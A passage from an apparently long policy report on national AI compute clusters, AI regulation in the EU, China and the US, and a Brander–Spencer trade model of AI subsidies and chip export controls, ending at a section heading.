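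A national cluster would also let a country keep running an open model after a decision like the suspension of Fable 5. But almost all of these clusters use American chips, so they offer less protection against losing the hardware supply. Existing chips would keep working for years, but a government would still need the US to allow sales of replacements or additional chips.

Critics doubt that European customers will use so much capacity. Internet Policy Review's *The AI Gigafactory* questions whether many start-ups want to develop foundation models, the large general-purpose models that others build on, and warns that the EU could end up subsidising the companies it wants to depend on less. A report covered by Science|Business notes that private companies such as Nebius in the Netherlands already rent out chips by the hour, and recommends that the EU start with smaller facilities. The Brussels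 think tank CEPS (2025) argues that Europe should stop trying to match the largest models and work on reliable AI for industry and public services.

The €30 billion gigafactory plan equals about 16 days of what American companies will spend on data centres in 2026. That is too little to catch up with them, but a lot to spend on medium-sized models for start-ups.

Low use is a danger, as China's underused data centres show. The EU's payment method reduces the risk to taxpayers because governments pay nothing for a site that never opens, but some risk remains because they will have promised to buy time whether or not researchers and start-ups want it. Figures on how many node hours EuroHPC has awarded don't show how many were used, because a project can leave some of its time unused.

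Models trained on public compute have been respectable but not leading. Mistral trained its early Mistral 7B on Leonardo, an EU supercomputer in Italy, then complained about Europe's lack of computing power and started building its own infrastructure, according to S&P Global (2025). Public compute thus helped a start-up that later raised private money, which is probably the most a shared machine can do for a frontier developer. Synthesia, a British AI video company, would be hard to attract even for smaller jobs. It told S&P Global that supercomputers' specialised software makes commercial work harder to move than it is between ordinary clouds.

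Switzerland's Apertus shows that chips alone are not enough to produce a leading model. Swiss universities trained it on the public Alps supercomputer and released it in September 2025. It has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens, so by the usual rule of thumb its training took about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations. That is almost twice as many as DeepSeek used for V3, yet Apertus does much worse on general tests. Part of the reason is that its developers chose to use only openly available data and to respect websites' requests not to collect their text. In India, Sarvam's allocation came to about 18 million chip hours, more than six times what V3's training run took, but Sarvam's models have not caught up with DeepSeek's either. DeepSeek's figure leaves out its failed experiments, so the real difference in chip hours is smaller.

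These cases suggest that renting chips for developers who have already shown they can use them, as South Korea and India do, is better than building very large sites before finding users. A government can stop renting after six months if a team does badly, and it doesn't have to guess which chips will be best in 2028. But renting depends on providers being willing to rent out chips. When chips are scarce, a country without its own data centres has to compete for them with companies that can pay more. After November 2026, some providers will also be waiting for a licence.

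## How regulation differs and what it costs developers

A developer with enough computing power still has to follow the rules of every market where it sells its models. The European Union has the most detailed law for developers of large models. China reviews AI services before the public can use them and controls what they produce. The United States has no comprehensive federal AI law, so developers there are subject to a few state laws, their own voluntary promises to the White House, and occasional emergency orders such as the one that took Fable 5 off the market.

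| Stage | European Union | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| During development | Notify the European Commission of very large models | Check samples of the training data | No general federal duty |
| Before release | Documentation, copyright policy, summary of training data; risk assessment for very large models | Security assessment and registration of public services | Published safety framework and model report for the largest developers in California |
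| After release | Report serious incidents, answer information requests | Filter and label output | Report serious incidents in California |
| Main penalty | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | Suspension of the service | Up to $1 million per violation in California |

### The EU's duties for general-purpose models

The EU AI Act regulates "general-purpose" models, which can do many tasks and are built into other companies' products. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, this category covers models trained with more than 10²³ operations. Models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations count as posing "systemic risk", meaning possible large-scale harm to health, safety, rights or society.

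European Commission's *Article 53*, the official text as amended in July 2026, lists four duties for every developer of a general-purpose model:

- keep technical documentation on training, testing and evaluation, and give it to regulators on request
- tell companies that build on the model what it can and can't do
- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law
- publish a summary of the training data

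Developers that release a model's parameters under a free licence are exempt from the first two duties, unless the model poses systemic risk. Developers of systemic-risk models must also test them, reduce the risks they find, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents. *How to Comply With the EU's AI Act* lists reporting deadlines of two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a cybersecurity breach and ten for a death.

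Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 is well above the systemic-risk threshold, while DeepSeek's V3 and Alibaba's Qwen3-235B are at less than half of it. The Commission can still put a model below the threshold in the systemic-risk class, but unless it does, the two Chinese developers would have to provide little more than a copyright policy and a data summary. The threshold will apply to more small developers as computing gets cheaper. The chips that South Korea lent each of its chosen teams for six months could probably already train a model above it.

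Most leading developers follow a voluntary Code of Practice to show that they comply. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI among the signatories. Meta refused to sign in 2025. A company that does not sign has to convince the Commission that its own methods are adequate.

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission's AI Office has been able to demand information, test models, order changes and take a model off the market. The Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* says the office still prefers to start with technical discussions. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* says the office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August and asked the developers of systemic-risk models extra questions. *EU AI Act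 Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026) reports more than 30 recipients but dates the requests to 1 September. The August date is probably right, because Mätzler's firm represents developers in the EU.

### What the EU delayed in 2026

In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI. The law firm Cooley lists the new dates.

| Obligation | Old date | New date |
|---|---|---|
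| High-risk systems, such as those for hiring, education or credit | August 2026 | December 2027 |
| High-risk AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices | August 2027 | August 2028 |
| High-risk systems for public authorities | August 2026 | August 2030 |
| Machine-readable labels on AI-generated content, for systems already on sale | August 2026 | December 2026 |

The delay happened mainly because technical standards for high-risk systems weren't ready. The duties for general-purpose models did not change, so the delay helps a bank that uses AI to assess borrowers much more than it helps OpenAI or Mistral. Since 2 December 2026, a new rule has banned developers from selling an image generator in the EU if users can foreseeably make sexual images of real people without their consent and the system lacks adequate safeguards.

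Another change favours companies that build both a model and a product based on it. The AI Office now supervises these products itself, with exceptions for sectors such as finance and policing. OpenAI therefore deals mainly with one regulator for ChatGPT, while a start-up that builds a chatbot on OpenAI's model may have to deal with national authorities.

In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, the law professor Raposo (2026) calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" because they postpone the demands on high-risk systems without reducing them much. That seems a fair description of the delays, though medium-sized companies did get simpler paperwork. *Europe's red-tape bonfire has pleased almost no one* (Stan, 2026) reports that industry still finds the EU's deregulation too slow, while digital-rights groups think it goes too far.

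### Registration and content rules in China

China's main rules are its Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023. They cover services for the public in mainland China, but not research or tools that a company uses only internally. A service that could influence public opinion, which in practice includes any general chatbot, needs a security assessment and registration with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, and approval often takes months.

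A national standard describes the tests. The developer's staff must check at least 4,000 randomly chosen items of training data, and at least 96% must be free of illegal or harmful content. The model must refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions, such as requests for help in undermining the state. It may refuse no more than 5% of a set of permitted questions on subjects such as Chinese history and politics, so a developer can't pass by making the model avoid these subjects.

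The tests themselves take little work. At five minutes per item, one person can check 4,000 items in about 333 hours, or eight weeks. Filtering trillions of words of training text and waiting for approval are probably much larger burdens. At the recent pace of progress on Epoch AI's index, a two-month wait for approval puts a model about 2.3 points further behind the frontier when it reaches the market.

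Developers have to keep filtering forbidden content after release, and since September 2025 they have also had to label AI-generated material. The regulator had registered 346 services by March 2025, so the process has not kept newcomers out. A company that builds on a registered model goes through a simpler local procedure, which gives Chinese start-ups a reason to use Alibaba's or DeepSeek's models rather than foreign ones.

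### State laws and federal policy in the United States

The most important state law is California's SB 53, in force since January 2026. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's systemic-risk threshold. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and, before releasing a new model, a report on how they applied it. All covered developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on 1 January 2027, is similar but gives developers 72 hours to report an incident.

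The Trump administration wants a single federal policy instead of separate state laws. The House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation in May 2025, but the Senate removed it. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. In *A National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published in March, the White House asked Congress to legislate. The framework would override state AI laws without creating a new regulator, according to *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026), an entry in AGORA's database of AI policies. The entry still listed the framework as a proposal in July.

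A single federal law could save developers the expense of following many different state laws. But SB 53 exempts small developers from its heaviest duties, so replacing it would mostly help large companies. Congress could also replace SB 53 with a stricter law. Mills reports that a bill the Democratic senators Schatz and Warner introduced in September 2026 would create an AI Safety Board and allow fines of up to $250,000 per violation per day.

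The administration has itself become more cautious. *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Klare, 2026) cites an executive order and a national security memorandum from June 2026. The executive order encourages developers to give the government and some operators of critical infrastructure access to advanced models 30 days before release. Earlier drafts had asked for 90 days, according to *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (Washington Technology, 2026). Participation is voluntary, but ten days after Trump signed the executive order, the Commerce Department issued its compulsory order against Anthropic.

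### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI, signed an accord with Trump that covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. Basu (2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

The accord had no dates until December. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists the deadlines that the companies have now accepted:

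- By 31 December 2026, each company will form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls.
- By 31 January 2027, each will have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

The commitments are voluntary. A company can meet the December deadline by signing a contract with an auditor, who has no deadline for finishing the work. The accord could still matter commercially, because a bank or a government department might start to ask every AI supplier for an audit, including companies that never signed it.

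### Where a model is sold and where its developer is based

Some rules depend on where a company sells a model, and others on where the company is based. The EU AI Act covers developers that put models on the EU market, wherever they are based (Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). Mistral and OpenAI therefore have the same duties when they sell similar models in France, and neither has those duties for a model it sells only in Brazil. China's registration rules also depend on the market, so Alibaba doesn't need to register a chatbot that it offers only outside China.

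Rules that apply to companies because of their home country can put them at a disadvantage in every market. When the Commerce Department restricted Fable 5, Anthropic lost customers in Europe and Asia while Moonshot could keep serving them. China's approval requirements for H200 purchases and foreign travel burden Chinese developers but not American ones. Only American companies have signed the White House accord, so it is a mild example of the same problem. State laws such as SB 53 are harder to classify because they can apply to any developer with enough business in the state, but in practice most of the companies they affect are American.

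Only rules that apply based on where a company is located can burden domestic firms alone. Rules that apply to every company selling in a market may burden foreign firms more. For example, developers based outside the EU must appoint a representative there before selling a general-purpose model in the EU, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 54*, though most open models are exempt.

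Market rules can still favour foreign companies indirectly, because they do less harm to a company that depends less on that market. Suppose a European developer earns 70% of its revenue in the EU and an American one earns 20% there. If both have to delay a year's main product by a month in the EU, and sales are steady over the year, the European company loses 5.8% of its annual revenue and the American one 1.7%. The American company can also release the product at home first, learn from users there and bring a better version to Europe.

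Large companies can also afford specialists to negotiate with regulators and help write codes of practice. Brundage, in *Feedback on the Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, judged the heaviest requirements in an early draft mostly feasible for big companies, which is little evidence that small ones could meet them. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher, so it takes a larger share of turnover from companies with a turnover below €500 million. A company with a turnover of €50 million could in theory be fined 30% of it. Regulators are supposed to keep fines proportionate, but investors may still worry about the maximum.

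### Estimates of compliance costs

Nobody has published a good measurement of what the AI Act costs frontier developers. The closest estimate is The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Cost Analysis* (2023), which put the cost at 0.07% to 1.34% of the total investment in a model trained with 10²⁴ to 10²⁶ operations. The think tank estimated the cost of each duty in a draft by the European Parliament and compared the total with estimates of what such models cost to develop. The think tank was arguing for stricter rules at the time, and the draft differed from the final law. Still, the true cost would have to be more than seven times the study's highest estimate to reach 10% of the investment in a model.

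More figures exist for high-risk systems, but they vary widely. 송 (2026), in *EU 고위험 AI 규제 2027년 12월로 미뤘지만…유럽 기업의 미국 추격엔 여전히 부담*, gives a figure of €29,300 per system per year. That matches a 2021 study for the Commission, which added up the work needed to meet five requirements for a system that cost €170,000 to develop. This is 17% of the development cost, but only for a company that had met none of the requirements before. Germany's statistical office estimated about $600,000 to get started and $100,000 a year after that. Over five years, the German figures are roughly six times the Commission's. The two calculations probably assume very different systems, and neither covers a large language model.

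A developer's size matters more than the exact cost of compliance. Suppose that documentation, copyright work and the data summary cost €0.5 million a year, and that the additional duties for systemic-risk models cost €2.5 million.

| | Small developer with a €50 million budget | Large developer with a €10 billion budget |
|---|---|---|
| Basic duties only, €0.5 million | 1% | Not applicable |
| All duties, €3 million | 6% | 0.03% |

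A small developer that stays below the systemic-risk threshold spends 1% of its budget on compliance, about 33 times the large developer's share. If it trains one model above the threshold, its share rises to 200 times the large developer's. The extra €2.5 million in compliance costs would have rented about 45 Nvidia B300 chips for a year at November's Asian prices. A large developer's costs would be higher than this comparison assumes, because it releases more models and has more incidents to report, but they would hardly be 200 times as high.

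California avoids most of this problem by adding a revenue threshold to its computing threshold. The small developer in the example would not have to publish a framework under SB 53, whatever model it trained. The disadvantage is that a small company can also build a dangerous model, and computing costs are falling.

### Copyright and data rules

Copyright law affects what developers can train on and what they pay. In the EU, developers may copy publicly accessible works to train models unless the owner has reserved the right, for example with a machine-readable notice on a website. The AI Act requires developers to detect and respect these reservations. This requirement is meant to apply wherever the training takes place, so that a company can't gain an advantage by training abroad. But copying normally comes under the law of the country where it happens, so a developer that trains in France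 can face a French copyright claim that would be harder to bring against one that trains in Texas.

American courts decide case by case whether training on copyrighted work is "fair use", which doesn't need the copyright holder's permission. In June 2025 a federal judge ruled that Anthropic could train on books it had bought, but not keep a library of pirated copies. Anthropic later agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 books. Most start-ups could not survive a payment that large, but Anthropic had just raised $13 billion.

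The cost of licences can fall just as unequally. Amazon reportedly pays the New York Times at least $20 million a year, which would take more than a third of the small developer's €50 million budget. Requiring every developer to buy licences would therefore help authors but also protect the largest developers from competition. Chinese developers, too, must use lawful sources and respect intellectual property. Under the national standard, they must also reject any source in which more than 5% of the sampled content is illegal or harmful, a category that in China includes much political writing.

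Privacy law limits developers' use of personal data. In June 2024, Meta paused plans to train on Europeans' public posts after Ireland's data regulator objected, and it didn't start until May 2025. According to *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026), the European Commission proposed easing parts of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, in November 2025. The proposal was part of a wider package that the Commission said would save businesses €5 billion by 2029. That figure covers businesses of all kinds, so it doesn't show how much AI developers would save.

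### Delayed products in Europe

Several well-known AI products reached the EU months after their first release.

| Product | First release | EU release | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Bard | March 2023 | July 2023 | 4 months |
| Anthropic's Claude app | July 2023 | May 2024 | 10 months |
| Meta AI | September 2023 | March 2025 | 18 months |
| Apple Intelligence on iPhones | October 2024 | March 2025 | 5 months |
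| OpenAI's Sora | December 2024 | February 2025 | Almost 3 months |

Meta also excluded European companies and individuals from the licences of some open models that handle images. These cases show that regulation can keep new products from European users. But they are a poor guide to the typical delay, because products that launched everywhere at once attracted no attention. Companies may also blame a law for a delay that has other causes, such as translation or a shortage of chips.

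All five launches came before the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025. Google's and Meta's delays followed objections from data regulators, and Apple blamed the Digital Markets Act, an EU competition law. The suspension of Fable 5, the best-known interruption of 2026, was unrelated to European law.

### Lessons from privacy law, by analogy

The GDPR took effect in 2018, so economists have had time to study how it affected competition. In *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023), Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg tracked more than 27,000 websites and found that a week after the law took effect, the sites were using 15% fewer outside technology suppliers. The market for those suppliers became 17% more concentrated, largely because websites were more likely to drop small suppliers than Google.

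*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen, Kesler et al., 2022) studied 4.1 million apps in Google's store. About a third of the apps disappeared after the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect, and the number of new apps fell by half. *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (Demirer, Jiménez Hernández et al., 2024) compared European companies with similar American ones that used the same cloud provider. The European companies stored 26% less data and used 15% less computing power. The paper estimated that the GDPR had raised the cost of data by about 20% on average.

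These results support the idea that a market rule can favour large foreign companies even though it applies to everyone. But the GDPR covers almost every business that handles personal data, whereas the AI Office sent its first requests to a few dozen model developers. The AI Act also sets lighter duties for smaller models, while the GDPR makes few such allowances for smaller firms. The comparison with the GDPR is more convincing for start-ups that build high-risk products than for frontier developers.

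### Does regulation lose the race?

Opponents of AI regulation often argue that a country that slows its own developers hands the lead to a rival that doesn't. The US vice-president, JD Vance, told the Paris summit in February 2025 that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off. A month later, OpenAI warned the US government that the Chinese Communist Party was determined to overtake America by 2030. The argument has some force for rules that apply only to developers based in the country, because foreign rivals don't have to follow them, but it is weaker for rules that cover every company selling in the same market.

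In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) argues that the case for deregulating AI to gain a national lead depends on three premises: that removing rules speeds up innovation, that a lead gained through speed will last, and that the lead makes the country safer. Abiri rejects all three and argues that if every government reasons this way, each removes its safeguards, none gains a lasting advantage, and all are exposed to the same dangers.

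On the first premise, Abiri notes that the gap between the best US and Chinese models shrank from 9% to 2% in 13 months. Percentages can be misleading here, but Chinese developers are also only months behind on Epoch AI's index. Any single advance therefore spreads quickly, which supports Abiri. But American developers have stayed ahead for years by producing new advances, and even a short lead could matter if AI speeds up AI research.

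The second premise has little support in the case of frontier developers. The estimated compliance costs are small compared with the differences in capital and chips. A 30-day delay before release would set an American developer back about 1.2 points on Epoch's index, compared with a lead of 4.5 points over China in July 2026. A 90-day delay would set it back about 3.5 points, most of the lead. Even the longer delay would affect only the public models, because the developer could keep working on its next model during that time.

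Comparisons between countries also give no sign that the AI Act is what holds Europe back. Chinese developers have to register their chatbots and pass political tests, yet they are the closest rivals of American developers. The United Kingdom relies on existing sector regulators rather than a general AI law, as Prabhakar and colleagues explain, but Stanford HAI counted one notable British model in 2025, the same number as in France, although such small counts prove little.

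Abiri goes further and argues that good rules often help innovation, citing environmental standards that "created Tesla and BYD". This overstates the role of regulation, since both carmakers also received large subsidies. One of the reviews Abiri cites, by Dechezleprêtre and Sato, found that environmental rules generally had small effects on competitiveness. The GDPR studies suggest that the effects on small companies can be larger.

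The third premise is the hardest to test. Abiri expects deregulation to make propaganda and cyberattacks easier in the near term, to spread knowledge of biological weapons later, and eventually to lead companies to release systems that nobody can control. In 2025, a Chinese espionage group used Anthropic's coding agent, which shows that an adversary can exploit a leading American model, so domestic safeguards have some security value. But if capabilities spread as quickly as Abiri argues, an adversary can soon get similar abilities from a developer in another country. National rules would then only delay some of these dangers, unless other governments accepted comparable limits.

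## Why one country's subsidies and restrictions provoke another's

Subsidies and export controls can lead governments into a trap like the one Abiri describes for deregulation. *Export Subsidies and International Market Share Rivalry* (Brander and Spencer, 1984) gives the standard economic model of this trap. In the model, a subsidy can make a country richer at a rival's expense, and the rival's best response is then to subsidize too.

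### A model with two countries and two developers

Suppose that countries A and B each have one AI developer. The two developers offer the same service and sell it only to customers in other countries. The more they sell in total, the lower the price:

price = 100 − A's output − B's output

Each unit costs 40 to produce. The governments announce their subsidies first, and then each developer chooses its output, taking the other's as given. If A's government pays its developer *s* per unit, the developer's profit is (price − 40 + *s*) × its output, and it earns most by producing (60 + *s* − B's output) ÷ 2. B's developer follows the same rule with its own subsidy, *t*. Solving the two rules together gives:

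A's output = (60 + 2*s* − *t*) ÷ 3

B's output = (60 + 2*t* − *s*) ÷ 3

The national gain is the developer's profit minus what the government spends on the subsidy. The subsidy itself cancels out, because the developer receives exactly what the government pays:

A's national gain = (price − 40) × A's output

With no subsidies, each developer sells 20 units at a price of 60, and each country gains 20 × 20 = 400.

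If A's government pays its developer 12 per unit, that developer sells 28 units, B's developer sells 16, and the price falls to 56. A gains 16 × 28 = 448 and B gains 16 × 16 = 256. A's government spends 336, but its developer's profit rises by 384.

A comes out ahead because B's developer cuts its output. Without the subsidy, A's developer could announce that it would sell 28 units, but B's developer would have no reason to believe it, because if B's cut back to 16, A's would earn most by selling only 22. The subsidy makes the higher output profitable and therefore believable. A one-off grant of the same size would not have this effect because it would not change the profit on each extra unit. In this respect, cheap electricity and computing vouchers are more like the model's subsidy than a state fund's purchase of shares is.

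B's government can raise its country's gain from 256 to 288 by paying 12 as well. Each developer then sells 24 units at a price of 52, and each country gains 12 × 24 = 288. Neither government wants to change its subsidy, because the best subsidy in this simple version of the model is half the developer's output, which is 12. Each country would gain 400 if neither paid a subsidy, but if one government stopped paying on its own, its country's gain would fall to 256.

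The two countries would gain even more by taxing their exports. A tax of 15 each would raise the price to 70 and each country would gain 450, much as if the developers had formed a cartel. Brander and Spencer conclude that exporting countries have good reason to agree to limit subsidies and also good reason to cheat, so such agreements need regular reinforcement.

### Raising a rival's costs

The same formulas apply to export restrictions. Suppose A's government stops selling advanced chips to B, and B's developer has to use slower ones, which raises its cost per unit from 40 to 52. A's developer then sells 24 units and B's sells 12, at a price of 64. A gains 24 × 24 = 576 and B gains 12 × 12 = 144. If B finds a way to raise A's costs by 12 too, each developer sells 16 units at a price of 68, and each country gains 256.

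The last column of the table shows how much customers gain, which is the difference between the most they would have paid and what they did pay. In this model it equals half the square of total output.

| | Price | A's gain | B's gain | Customers' gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 60 | 400 | 400 | 800 |
| A subsidises | 56 | 448 | 256 | 968 |
| Both subsidise | 52 | 288 | 288 | 1,152 |
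| A restricts | 64 | 576 | 144 | 648 |
| Both restrict | 68 | 256 | 256 | 512 |

The restriction raises A's gain by 176, compared with 48 for the subsidy, and costs the government nothing. If A is the only country that subsidises, its gain peaks at a subsidy of 15, because the government pays for every unit sold. With a restriction, A's gain keeps rising until B's costs reach 70 and its developer leaves the market. A would then gain 900.

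B could respond to the restriction with a subsidy, but a restriction of its own would help it much more. The best subsidy, 9 per unit, would raise B's gain from 144 to 162, while restricting something that A needs would raise it to 256. A country under export controls therefore has a strong reason to look for an input that its rival can't easily replace, such as the minerals that China refines.

### Why other countries prefer subsidies

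A hospital group in Brazil that buys AI services pays 60 with no intervention, 52 if both governments subsidise and 68 if both restrict. It benefits from a subsidy war that neither A nor B wants, at no cost to Brazilian taxpayers. When both countries restrict, customers lose 288, as much as A and B lose together. These effects give governments elsewhere a reason to accept cheap Chinese models and object to American export controls, whatever they think of either country.

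An importing government can also collect part of the subsidy through a tariff. Brander and Spencer show that the government's best tariff rises when exporters receive subsidies, and that its tariff revenue is then 30% higher. With the numbers used here, revenue would rise from 450 to about 588. A tax on foreign digital services might collect part of an AI subsidy in the same way.

Not everyone in an importing country gains from a foreign subsidy. If the country has its own AI developers, as France and South Korea do, they have to compete with the subsidised price. Customers may also come to regret using the cheap service if it drives out the alternatives and its price later rises.

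In the model, subsidies even help the world as a whole. When both countries subsidise, the combined gain of A, B and their customers rises from 1,600 to 1,728, because two developers with little competition would otherwise sell too little. Real subsidies may be less beneficial. *Industrial Policy and Trade Tensions in Strategic Sectors* (Rotunno, Ruta and Verma, 2026) finds that recent subsidies and import tariffs in such sectors lowered global welfare by distorting production and harming other countries. Because this finding covers both policies, it is not a direct test of subsidies alone.

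### Assumptions that change the result

The case for subsidies depends on how companies compete. Eaton and Grossman, in *Optimal trade and industrial policy under oligopoly*, showed that if companies set prices rather than quantities, the best policy is generally to tax exports. When a subsidised company cuts its price, its rival does too and both countries gain less, whereas a tax leads the company to raise its price, which allows its rival to do the same.

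For example, suppose that the two services differ slightly and that each developer sells 100 − 2 × its own price + its rival's price. With costs of 40 per unit, both charge 60 and each country gains 800. If A pays a subsidy of 12 per unit, the prices fall to 53.6 and 58.4, and A's gain drops to about 696. A tax of 3 per unit instead of the subsidy would raise A's gain slightly above 800, to about 804. Restrictions would still help A, however. Raising B's costs by 12 per unit would increase A's gain to about 933, because B's developer would charge more.

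Governments can't easily tell whether companies in an industry compete on quantity or price, as Bian, Head and Orr point out. A developer short of chips is probably closer to competing on quantity, because it can serve only as many users as its computing power allows. Cloud companies that all host the same open-weight model compete mainly on price.

Some evidence from other industries fits the original model. In *Market Reactions to Export Subsidies*, Desai and Hines (2004) studied how share prices responded to news in November 1997 that the World Trade Organization might force the United States to end an export subsidy. American exporters' share prices fell sharply, with marked declines among companies with high profit margins. This suggests that the subsidy was worth most to companies with some market power, as the model predicts. But share prices reflect what shareholders gain, which can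 differ from what the country gains after paying for the subsidy.

The subsidy also has to be worth the taxes that pay for it. A gains 48 on spending of 336, so a subsidy of 12 leaves A worse off if raising each 100 of tax revenue costs the economy more than about 114. Brander and Spencer give this warning themselves, and add that any plausible argument for subsidies encourages companies to lobby for them.

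The case for a subsidy is even weaker when each country has several developers, because companies from the same country take customers from each other. With one developer in each country, the best one-sided subsidy raises the national gain by 12.5%. With three identical developers in each, which is closer to the real market, it raises the gain by only about 2%.

**Lost chip sales.** The example leaves out the profit a country loses when it withholds chips. Suppose A's chipmaker earned 8 on the chips behind each unit of AI output in both countries, and B switches entirely to its own chips. The chipmaker loses 160 on the 20 units that B used to produce with A's chips, and gains 32 from the four extra units that A's developer now sells. A still gains 48 overall from the restriction, but it would lose if the chipmaker earned more than 11 per unit.

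With these numbers, a duty would serve A better than a ban. If A charged 12 on the chips used for each unit and B kept buying them, A would be 288 ahead, because the duty would bring in 144 and the chipmaker would keep most of its sales. This is an economic argument for a measure like the 25% charge on H200 exports, as long as the Chinese buyer bears the cost.

**Learning by doing.** Chipmakers get better at making chips by making more of them. A ban gives B's chipmakers customers who would otherwise have bought from A, so B's cost disadvantage may shrink over time. If B catches up, A's developer loses its advantage and A's chipmaker doesn't get its customers back, which leaves A 160 a year worse off than before the ban. Each such year cancels more than three years of the earlier gain of 48. Whether A gains overall therefore depends on how long B takes to catch up, and Huawei's small output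 suggests that China will need years.

Subsidised research often helps foreigners too, especially when developers publish their methods or models. Suppose a research programme cuts costs by 12 for A's developer and by 6 for B's. B still gains 400, the same as before, so its government has no economic reason to retaliate. It may even prefer to save its own money and wait for A's next results.

American and Chinese developers also sell in their own countries, where a higher price hurts local customers. If every customer lived in A, the restriction would cost them 152 and leave A only 24 better off. Subsidies look better when home customers are counted, because they benefit from the lower price.

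**Security.** A government may want to weaken a rival even if its own country also loses. If the chipmaker's margin in the example were 12, the ban would make A 16 worse off but B 256 worse off. A government that expected B to use its AI industry for military purposes might accept its own loss of 16. B's government might also pay for a chip industry that would never be profitable, so that nobody could cut off its chip supply.

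National security and geopolitical motives are now common. *Industrial Policy as Market-Shaping Competition* (Martín Espejo, 2026), which covers China, the European Union and the United States, reports that more than a third of the US measures with a stated motive in 2020–2022 cited one of these, and that the share then rose further. Governments gave security reasons far more often for trade restrictions than for subsidies. The profit model is therefore a better guide to subsidies than to export controls, and offering more trade may do little to persuade a government to lift a control.

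### Who captures a compute subsidy

The trade model assumes that the developer keeps the whole subsidy, but in practice its suppliers can raise their prices. Suppose that A pays a subsidy of 12 per unit and a foreign chip or cloud company raises its price by 6. A's developer then sells 24 units at a price of 58, and A's national gain falls to 288, below the 400 it had without a subsidy. This subsidy leaves A worse off than having none once foreign suppliers capture more than about 14% of it.

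Two recent models describe how subsidies are shared between AI developers and the companies that build products on their systems. Neither includes rival countries, but both show how a subsidy can fail to have its intended effect.

Qian, Mehra and Liu (2025), in *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation*, consider one model provider and two competing customers, such as two companies that sell legal assistants. Each customer prepares specialised data and pays the provider to fine-tune the model on it, which means training the model further for a particular job. Each unit of data improves the product by one unit, but the costs rise with the square of the amount:

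provider's computing cost = *c* × data²

customer's preparation cost = *v* × data²

The provider first sets one price for fine-tuning and another for each use of the finished model. The customers then decide how much data to use, and after that they set the prices of their own products. The government pays a fixed share of the provider's computing cost.

The provider responds by charging less for fine-tuning. The companies that fine-tune its model then use more data, their products improve, and more people buy them. Consumers and the provider always gain, but these companies gain only if computing is fairly cheap. When computing is expensive, they do little fine-tuning and save little from the lower price, while they spend more on preparing data and pay a higher price for each use of the model. The subsidy can therefore reduce the profits of the companies that governments often hope to help.

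Qian and colleagues also find that consumers gain more than the government spends only if *c* + 2*v* is below a certain level and the government doesn't pay too large a share of the cost. (One passage in the paper gives the opposite advice, but it contradicts the paper's own proof.) As chips get cheaper, a subsidy that used to cost more than consumers gained from it could come to cost less than they gain. This is a strict test, because it ignores the extra profits of the provider and its customers.

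Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of AI Foundation Models*, study a subsidy for using a model rather than for running it. In the first period, a developer sells access to a business customer, which adapts the model for its own users. In the second, a rival developer arrives and the customer can switch. The first developer sets a high or low fee and decides how open to make its model. Openness makes the model easier to adapt but also makes the rival's model easier to adopt. The more the customer uses the first model, the more it learns about adapting it, which gives the customer a reason to stay.

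When such learning is strong, the developer charges the low fee to build the customer's experience. A small subsidy raises use, which makes the high fee more attractive. Within a range of learning strengths, the developer switches to the high fee and makes its model less open. The table applies the paper's formulas and illustrative values, with a subsidy of 0.5 per unit and a learning strength of 0.185.

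| | No subsidy | With subsidy |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's fee | 0.8 | 2.5 |
| Fee the customer pays after the subsidy | 0.8 | 2.0 |
| Use in the first period | 3.4 | 2.1 |
| Use in the second period | 8.6 | 8.1 |
| Developer's profit | 9.6 | 11.7 |
| Customer's profit | 25.2 | 22.2 |

The government spends about 5.1 and use of the model falls. The developer gains 2.1, the customer loses 3.0, and the customer's users lose as well.

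With these values, this bad result occurs only at learning strengths between about 0.180 and 0.187, in a model that allows values up to about 0.25. Between about 0.050 and 0.066, the subsidy leads the developer to open its model fully and let the customer go. Both developers, the customer and its users then gain, before counting the public cost. The sudden changes also come partly from allowing only two fees. A real developer could raise its price by a few per cent and keep a few per cent of the subsidy.

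A government can reduce these losses by making its support depend on prices. Xu and colleagues suggest studying conditions on both the fee and openness, since a developer held to one could adjust the other. They did not test such conditions. The risk is greatest for countries that import both chips and models. If a European government pays local companies to use an American model, any increase in its price sends European tax money to the United States.

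### Do governments match one another's measures?

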